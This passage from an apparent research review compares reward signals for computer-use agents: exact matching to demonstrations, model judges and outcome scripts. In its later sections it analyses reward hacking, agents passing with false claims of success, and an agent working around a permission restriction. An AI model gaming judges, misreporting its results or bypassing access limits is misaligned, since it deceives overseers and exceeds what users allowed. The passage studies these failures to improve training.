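| 2 | 95 | 1.25% | 14.74% | 97.89% | 14.74% |
| 3 | 75 | 3.33% | 17.33% | 100.00% | 20.00% |
| 4 | 45 | 0% | 24.44% | 93.33% | 22.22% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 90.00% | 0% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 90.00% | 0% |

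Kulkarni and colleagues argue that ToolRL's reward failed because it penalized valid alternatives, which become more common as tasks need more calls. Their ablation is strong evidence that this penalty can't be the whole explanation. TIER without execution uses no reference calls, so it gives every correct route full reward. The model trained with it still solved only 39 of the 235 tasks that need two or more calls, compared with 38 for ToolRL and 228 for the full TIER reward.

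The two weak rewards may have failed for the same reason, since neither checks whether the calls run. But checking execution alone wasn't enough. When the researchers kept that check but removed the one that compares calls with the tools' descriptions, the success rate was 12.63% for two calls, 6.67% for three, 2.22% for four, and zero beyond that. The model had learned to send most requests to a few tools that reliably ran, whether or not they answered the question.

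ToolRL's formula also penalizes a different order less than their explanation suggests. Suppose a user wants Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2. The reference searches, filters by cuisine and then filters by rating. If the agent filters by rating first, it makes the same three calls, but each filter takes its list from a different earlier call. Two of the five argument values therefore differ from the reference. On ToolRL's scale from −3 to 3, these are the scores:

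| Agent's calls | Correct? | ToolRL score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | 3.00 |
| Reference order, but with a rating threshold of 4.5 | No | 2.33 |
| Rating filter first | Yes | 1.67 |
| Rating filter left out | No | 0.78 |

The reward penalizes a correct alternative and wrongly scores it below an incorrect threshold. But the alternative still gets most of the available credit, so the penalty probably doesn't explain a success rate of zero. Some two-call tasks also have only one possible order, because the second call needs the first one's result.

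The ToolRL-trained model's other results suggest a broader failure. Its score on the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 64.3% before training to 37.3%, while training with TIER instead raised it to 68.9%. Some of the leaderboard's questions can't be answered with the available tools, so the model should make no call. Accuracy on these questions fell from 79.1% before training to 0.8% after ToolRL training. Penalties for alternative routes can't explain this drop, because making no call is the only correct response. In Qian and colleagues' original experiments, the same reward had clearly improved a 7B model's score on this leaderboard.

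Training on matching didn't make the ToolRL-trained model good at matching references either. On NestFUL, another benchmark, a set of calls is correct only if it runs and matches the reference exactly. The ToolRL-trained model succeeded 47.6% of the time, while the TIER-trained model, which hadn't trained on matching, succeeded 68.4% of the time.

The starting model's abilities probably mattered a lot. Without examples in its prompt, it solved none of the tasks that needed two or more calls, so outcome-only training had almost no successes to reinforce, while TIER could reward progress towards a solution. With three examples in the prompt, the untrained model solved 50–72% of the tasks at each length from two to six calls, far more than the ToolRL-trained model did. The main difficulty may therefore have been getting the model to attempt chains of calls at all, rather than keeping it from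 abandoning valid alternatives.

Removing the reference helps only if the new reward still scores better actions higher than worse ones. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded every well-formed action in ActionOPD, the model learned nothing from states where all four candidates were well formed.

### Why the costs differ so much

| Experiment | Source of the reference | Task | Success with a single reference | Success with the alternative |
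|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | One prepared route per type of task | Phone apps | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| LiteGUI | One recorded or checked action per state | Desktop tasks | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| PRO-CUA, same states | The agent's own successes | Live websites | 34.7% | 36.6–36.8% |
| Duplicated links | One marked element | A single click | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| TIER | One sequence of calls | Two to six calls | 16% | 97% |

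Single-reference rewards did little harm when the references came from the agent's own behavior or varied unpredictably between equivalent elements. In MobileGym, each type of task had one fixed reference route, so the reward rejected the same alternatives every time. An agent can adapt to a consistent rule, as the arithmetic models did when their checker rejected a formatting mark, but the MobileGym agent encountered each of the 192 training tasks only once and could not try the accepted route later. Longer training might have reduced the gap.

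The number of valid actions matters too. In the click experiment, four fifths of the training items had no known alternative, so the two rewards were identical for those items. LiteGUI's starting model, by contrast, had learned to use some of the alternatives in its sets, and single-reference training could damage that ability.

LiteGUI trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in the reward or the objective kept the model close to its distilled version. That could help explain the drop, since a small penalty protected live performance in GUI-Libra. But a penalty isn't sufficient, because the ToolRL-trained model in the TIER experiments still did badly with a weight of 0.04, at least eight times GUI-Libra's.

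An agent is more likely to need a second method on a longer task. Suppose there are two ways to open a menu, and each works 80% of the time, independently of the other. An agent that knows only one gets stuck 20% of the time, while an agent that tries both gets stuck 4% of the time. Consistent with this, the MobileGym agent trained on reference routes ended 144 attempts in loops, compared with 109 for the agent that could earn a reward by any route. However, Wang and colleagues also saw more loops in other restricted versions of their environment, so a narrow reward isn't the only possible cause.

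These factors changed together across experiments, along with the models, data and benchmarks, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares exact matching, semantic equivalence and outcome-backed labels on the same steps of a longer task. The click experiment compares exact matching with outcome-backed labels, but only for single clicks. PRO-CUA uses the same states for matching and grading, but its graders predict what an action would do without seeing the result. LiteGUI compares one reference with a list of references, MobileGym scores whole attempts, and TIER changes several parts of the reward at once.

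A direct test would start with one model working in software that can return to a saved state. At each state, the model would propose several actions, and the trainer would label each action in all three ways. To get the outcome-backed label, the trainer would execute the action and let the model finish the task several times. Separate copies of the model would then train on each type of label, using several random seeds, both with and without a KL penalty.

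The results should be reported separately for states with one valid action and states with several. If exact matching did worse only in states with several, false negatives would be the likely cause. If it did equally badly in states with one, there would be another cause, perhaps errors in the recorded demonstrations or scores that give no credit for progress.

Outcome labels would take the most time to produce. With 1,000 states, eight actions per state and four continuations per action, the software would have to return to a saved state 32,000 times. Chai and colleagues needed three seconds for each return on a simulated phone. At that rate, the returns would take about 27 hours on one machine, not counting the continuations. The model's proposals also change during training, so new actions would need new labels. A quicker first step would be to label one batch of proposals in all three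 ways and count how often the choice of label turns a positive GRPO advantage into a negative one.

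## Errors of judges and outcome checks, and tasks where the route matters

Labels that don't depend on a recording usually come from a model's judgment or a program that checks the result, and both make mistakes. For training, it matters how many mistakes they make and whether they keep rejecting the same valid routes. The single reference in MobileGym was harmful because it repeatedly rejected the same valid routes.

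### Judging single steps

*CUARewardBench* (2025) labels 346 desktop actions as good if they made success more likely and bad if they made it less likely. The annotators looked for good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable. They mostly left out redundant actions, which are hard to identify reliably. The best single model in the original tests, GLM-4.5V-106B, judged 67.9% of the actions correctly, compared with 52.6% for calling every action good. GPT-5 later reached 77.7% in tests by Shang and colleagues, whose own method reached 81.2%.

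Judges look much better on ordinary steps. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one model to check an agent's planning and another to check its individual actions. The two models agreed with people 88.7% and 90.6% of the time. But most agent steps are correct, so high agreement is easy to reach. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of 278 attempts for the benchmark CUAStepBench. Only about 500 of the 5,634 steps were mistakes, so a judge that approved every step would have agreed with the labels 91% of the time.

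Counting how many of those 500 mistakes a judge finds, and how many correct steps it rejects, is more informative. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other two and the approximate number of mistakes.

| Judge | Mistakes it caught | Rejections that were right | Correct steps it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge, using GPT-5-mini | 31% | 50% | 3% |
| SeekJudge, using DeepSeek and Gemini models | 43% | 49% | 4% |
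| Shang and colleagues, using Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 31% | 12% |

Exact matching probably rejects more correct steps than these judges do. In the hotel search, it rejected 17% of a flawless agent's steps even with four fixed steps added. But the judges missed between 43% and 69% of the mistakes, while matching misses very few, because a wrong action seldom agrees with the recording. When a judge rejected a step, it was right at most half the time, so a rejection is not clearly more reliable than a mismatch. Wan and colleagues kept attempts on which their own models were uncertain, so ordinary attempts should be somewhat easier to judge.

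People don't always agree about steps either. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of failed desktop attempts, two annotators independently picked the step that caused each of 204 failures. They chose the same step 85.8% of the time, which is good agreement given that this is harder than judging whether a single step was right or wrong.

A trainer can also discard doubtful labels. One method in *CUARewardBench* labels a step only if all three judges agree. The published scores imply that it labelled about 45% of the steps and got 83% of those right. The researchers didn't try it in training, and they warn that the discarded cases could include valuable examples. Those cases might well include unusual but correct routes.

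### Judging whole attempts

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 attempts from websites, phones and desktops. Three annotators labelled each attempt separately, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases its accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what it would have scored by marking every attempt as a failure.

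In two thirds of the wrong verdicts, the judge accepted an unfinished task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of what it had done. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%. A failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success therefore has a good chance of passing.

High overall agreement with people can hide this leniency. WebJudge, a widely used judge of web tasks, agreed with people 90% of the time in Bu and colleagues' study, but it accepted at least 22% of failed attempts in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The two studies used different attempts, but a single set could produce both figures. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed, a judge that accepts 59 of them and 9 of the 40 failures agrees with people 90% of the time.

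Access to the software helps a verifier judge attempts. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that can open files, query databases and look at the live screen after the agent has finished. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of the attempts that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures, compared with 27.9% for a judge that saw only the agent's record. It also accepted slightly fewer of the successes (71.3% against 75.0%), partly because the 22% of attempts it left undecided counted as failures. On AndroidWorld, it did better than the judge on both measures.

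### Random mistakes and fixed preferences

When Sun, Cheng and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same attempt, with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of verdicts changed. Like the errors of PRO-CUA's graders, these should largely average out over training because they don't favor or penalize any particular route.

A judge of the hotel search that always favors ticking breakfast first would give that step a reward of 1 and ticking any other filter first a reward of 0. This reproduces the exact-match reward without a recording. It could even be worse than using recordings from different demonstrators, whose habits vary, because a single judge applies the same preference throughout training.

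Using several judges helps only if their preferences differ. In Sun, Cheng and colleagues' tests, the strong judges tended to be wrong about the same attempts, and a majority vote of the best three gained only about one percentage point over the best one. For 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

A preference can enter through the criteria a judge uses. Rosset and colleagues found that when a language model writes criteria for a task, it often adds requirements the user never stated, which they call phantom criteria. For the hotel search, it might require the agent to compare prices on a second site. If the model sees the agent's attempt while writing the criteria, it tends to fit them to what the agent did, so Rosset and colleagues have it write the criteria from the task alone.

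The verifier in *VeriCUA* inspects the software before writing its criteria, but every mandatory requirement must come from the user's instruction. If the task is to save a note, the verifier can look for evidence in the folder where the app keeps its notes, but saving the note there isn't a condition for success. Under the same principle, a judge could refer to the usual way of filtering hotels without requiring the agent to use it.

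Shang and colleagues' judge goes further and writes down a preferred way of doing each part of the task, along with the expected result and any constraints. Its instructions allow other valid paths. Without these notes, the judge accepted about the same share of good actions (89.0% instead of 88.5%) but caught fewer bad ones (63.4% instead of 73.2%). So a judge can use a reference route without rejecting many more good actions, at least on that test.

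Some judges may also reject correct attempts because the route is unusual. The successes among *OSReward*'s hard cases include some that the agent reached by a convoluted path. GPT-5 accepted 43% of the hard-case successes, compared with 87% of successes in the full set, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted 91% of the hard-case successes. But people disagreed on most of the hard cases, so GPT-5's drop could have other causes. PRO-CUA's stricter grader may likewise have rejected valid exploration. A better test would give each judge pairs of correct attempts that differ only in their route and compare how often it accepts each one.

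Training can make a judge's weaknesses more harmful, because the agent learns what the judge accepts. Wan and colleagues trained agents against several judges and also scored every attempt with OSWorld's scripts. With CUAJudge as the reward, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but only 5.1 according to the scripts. With SeekJudge, the gains were 13.7 and 9.5 points. One advantage of having a reference is that an exact match leaves the agent much less room to exploit such weaknesses.

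### Scripts that reject correct solutions

The scripts treated as ground truth in comparisons like these can also assume one way of doing a task. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (February 2026) audited the scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a version of OSWorld whose maintainers had already corrected known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 361 tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of the attempts, or about 202. The researchers reviewed all the passed attempts and found no false successes.

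Two annotators who research such agents then reviewed the roughly 159 attempts that the scripts had failed. One found 37 correct attempts and the other 35, with 34 in common. The researchers overruled a script only when both annotators agreed. On that basis, the scripts had rejected 34 of about 236 correct attempts, or 14%, and the agent's true success rate was about 65%.

The researchers give three examples:

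- The task was to change Chrome's language to Korean. The agent did it with shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script failed it.
- The task was to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of accepted names.
- The task was to add a column to a table that used columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script looked only in column C.

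Only the Chrome example involves a different route. The second is a difference in wording, and the third comes from an unclear instruction. The scripts' 14% error rate includes all of these kinds of error, and the researchers don't say how many of the 34 cases were of each kind, so we can't tell how often the scripts rejected other routes.

The second review included only attempts that the scripts had failed, so the annotators presumably knew the original verdict. The corrections also favored the researchers' own verifier, whose accuracy rose from 83.1% against the scripts to 92.9% against the human labels. But the accuracy of all seven competing judges also rose, by 4 to 7 points. Some of the attempts that judges seem to have wrongly accepted, including in *VeriCUA*'s comparison, are therefore probably correct attempts that a script rejected.

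Wan and colleagues found similar errors on another benchmark. A model judge and the scripts disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 attempts, and a person who didn't know the source of each verdict agreed with the judge on 48.

A judge can evidently make many mistakes and still be a useful reward. Averaged over two models and three groups of OSWorld tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate on test tasks 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the scripts (standard error about 1.2 points), even though the scripts scored the test. SeekJudge's graded scores probably helped, but in one group of tasks its plain yes-or-no verdicts also beat the scripts (35.9% against 30.4%).

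### The right result by an unacceptable route

A defender of demonstrations can still object that some routes are wrong even when they lead to the right result. The agent might pay without asking for confirmation, or bypass a restriction. A careful person's recording includes the confirmation, so rewarding the agent for matching the recording discourages it from skipping that step.

Some benchmarks already have rules about the route. *OSReward* fails an agent that gives a correct answer without obtaining or checking it in the software. *CUARewardBench* fails attempts with harmful side effects, but its totals of 139 successes and 133 failures don't separate these from attempts that missed the goal, so we can't tell from them how often an agent gets the right result by unacceptable means.

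Rewarding only the outcome can encourage an agent to work around restrictions. Suppose a task leads to a page that the agent has no permission to open. In a group of eight attempts, the agent stops and reports the problem seven times, and once it gets around the restriction and finishes the task. GRPO gives the attempt with the workaround an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

Rosset and colleagues score the process and the outcome separately, partly because an agent can do everything right and still be blocked. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page gets full credit for the process, even though the outcome counts as a failure. Their verifier also checks separately for harmful actions that the user didn't ask for, such as adding an extra item to the cart. A trainer who used both scores could reward the seven agents that stopped, provided that the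 workaround lost process credit.

Matching a demonstration would help here only if someone had recorded the right response to the restriction. Datasets like Mind2Web consist of tasks that people completed, so they probably contain few examples of a person meeting a restriction and giving up. Demonstrations are more likely to show a confirmation, because it is part of completing the task properly.

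### One order that is free and one that isn't

In the hotel search, the order of some steps can matter while the order of others doesn't. Suppose the user now wants the agent to book a hotel, but adds, "Show me the hotel and the price before you pay." The agent has five steps: tick three filters, ask for approval and pay. It can tick the filters in any order, but it must tick them all before asking, so that the user approves the right hotel, and it must ask before paying.

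Five actions have 120 possible orders, six of which are correct. In this example, paying too early books the wrong hotel, and the request for approval leaves no trace in the booking.

| Check | Correct orders it accepts | Wrong orders it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with one recording | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Correct booking at the end | 6 of 6 | 24 |
| Correct booking, with approval after the filters and before payment | 6 of 6 | 0 |

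The second check accepts any order in which all three filters come before the payment. It doesn't distinguish asking at the right time from asking too early or after spending the money. Requiring a match with the recording rules out both mistakes, but also five of the six correct orders. Adding one rule to the final check fixes both problems.

The filters can be applied in any order, because neither the software nor the user requires a particular one. The user requires approval before payment, but the software would process the payment even if approval came later. A dependency graph like the one Abdelaziz and colleagues built would probably omit this rule, since it records when one tool needs another's output or a state that another creates. Someone would have to add the link from approval to payment.

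Exact matching does enforce the approval, but it gives the same zero for paying without permission as for ticking pool first.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

A separate check works only for rules that someone has stated. Users leave many rules out because they seem obvious, and a demonstrator may follow them without thinking. If the user hadn't mentioned approval, a recording of the demonstrator stopping to ask for it might be the only sign that it was needed.

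Such a rule is hard to tell from a habit, though. Every demonstrator might ask before paying because it is necessary, and tick breakfast first because it is at the top of the page. Both orders would be equally consistent across the recordings. With only one recording per task, we can't check for consistency.

Cleaning the recordings can also remove the evidence that a step was required. Mind2Web and OpenCUA's offline test both cut steps that seemed unnecessary. A second look at the booking dates changes nothing on the page, so it could seem redundant even if an employer requires it.

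Model judges don't solve this problem either. If a judge has to guess the unwritten rules, it may invent criteria and reject good routes. If it considers only the instruction, as *VeriCUA*'s does for its mandatory requirements, it will miss the rules that the user took for granted. Even a stated preference can be unclear. Rosset and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to book a restaurant through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, which some users would mind and others wouldn't.

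A sensible compromise is to use the recordings to suggest rules and have a person decide which ones are real. In the booking task, that person would confirm that approval must come before payment and reject the rule that breakfast must come before pool. This takes far less work than recording all six orders. Until the person has decided, it is safer to follow the recording for actions the agent can't undo, such as a payment, than for a checkbox it can clear.
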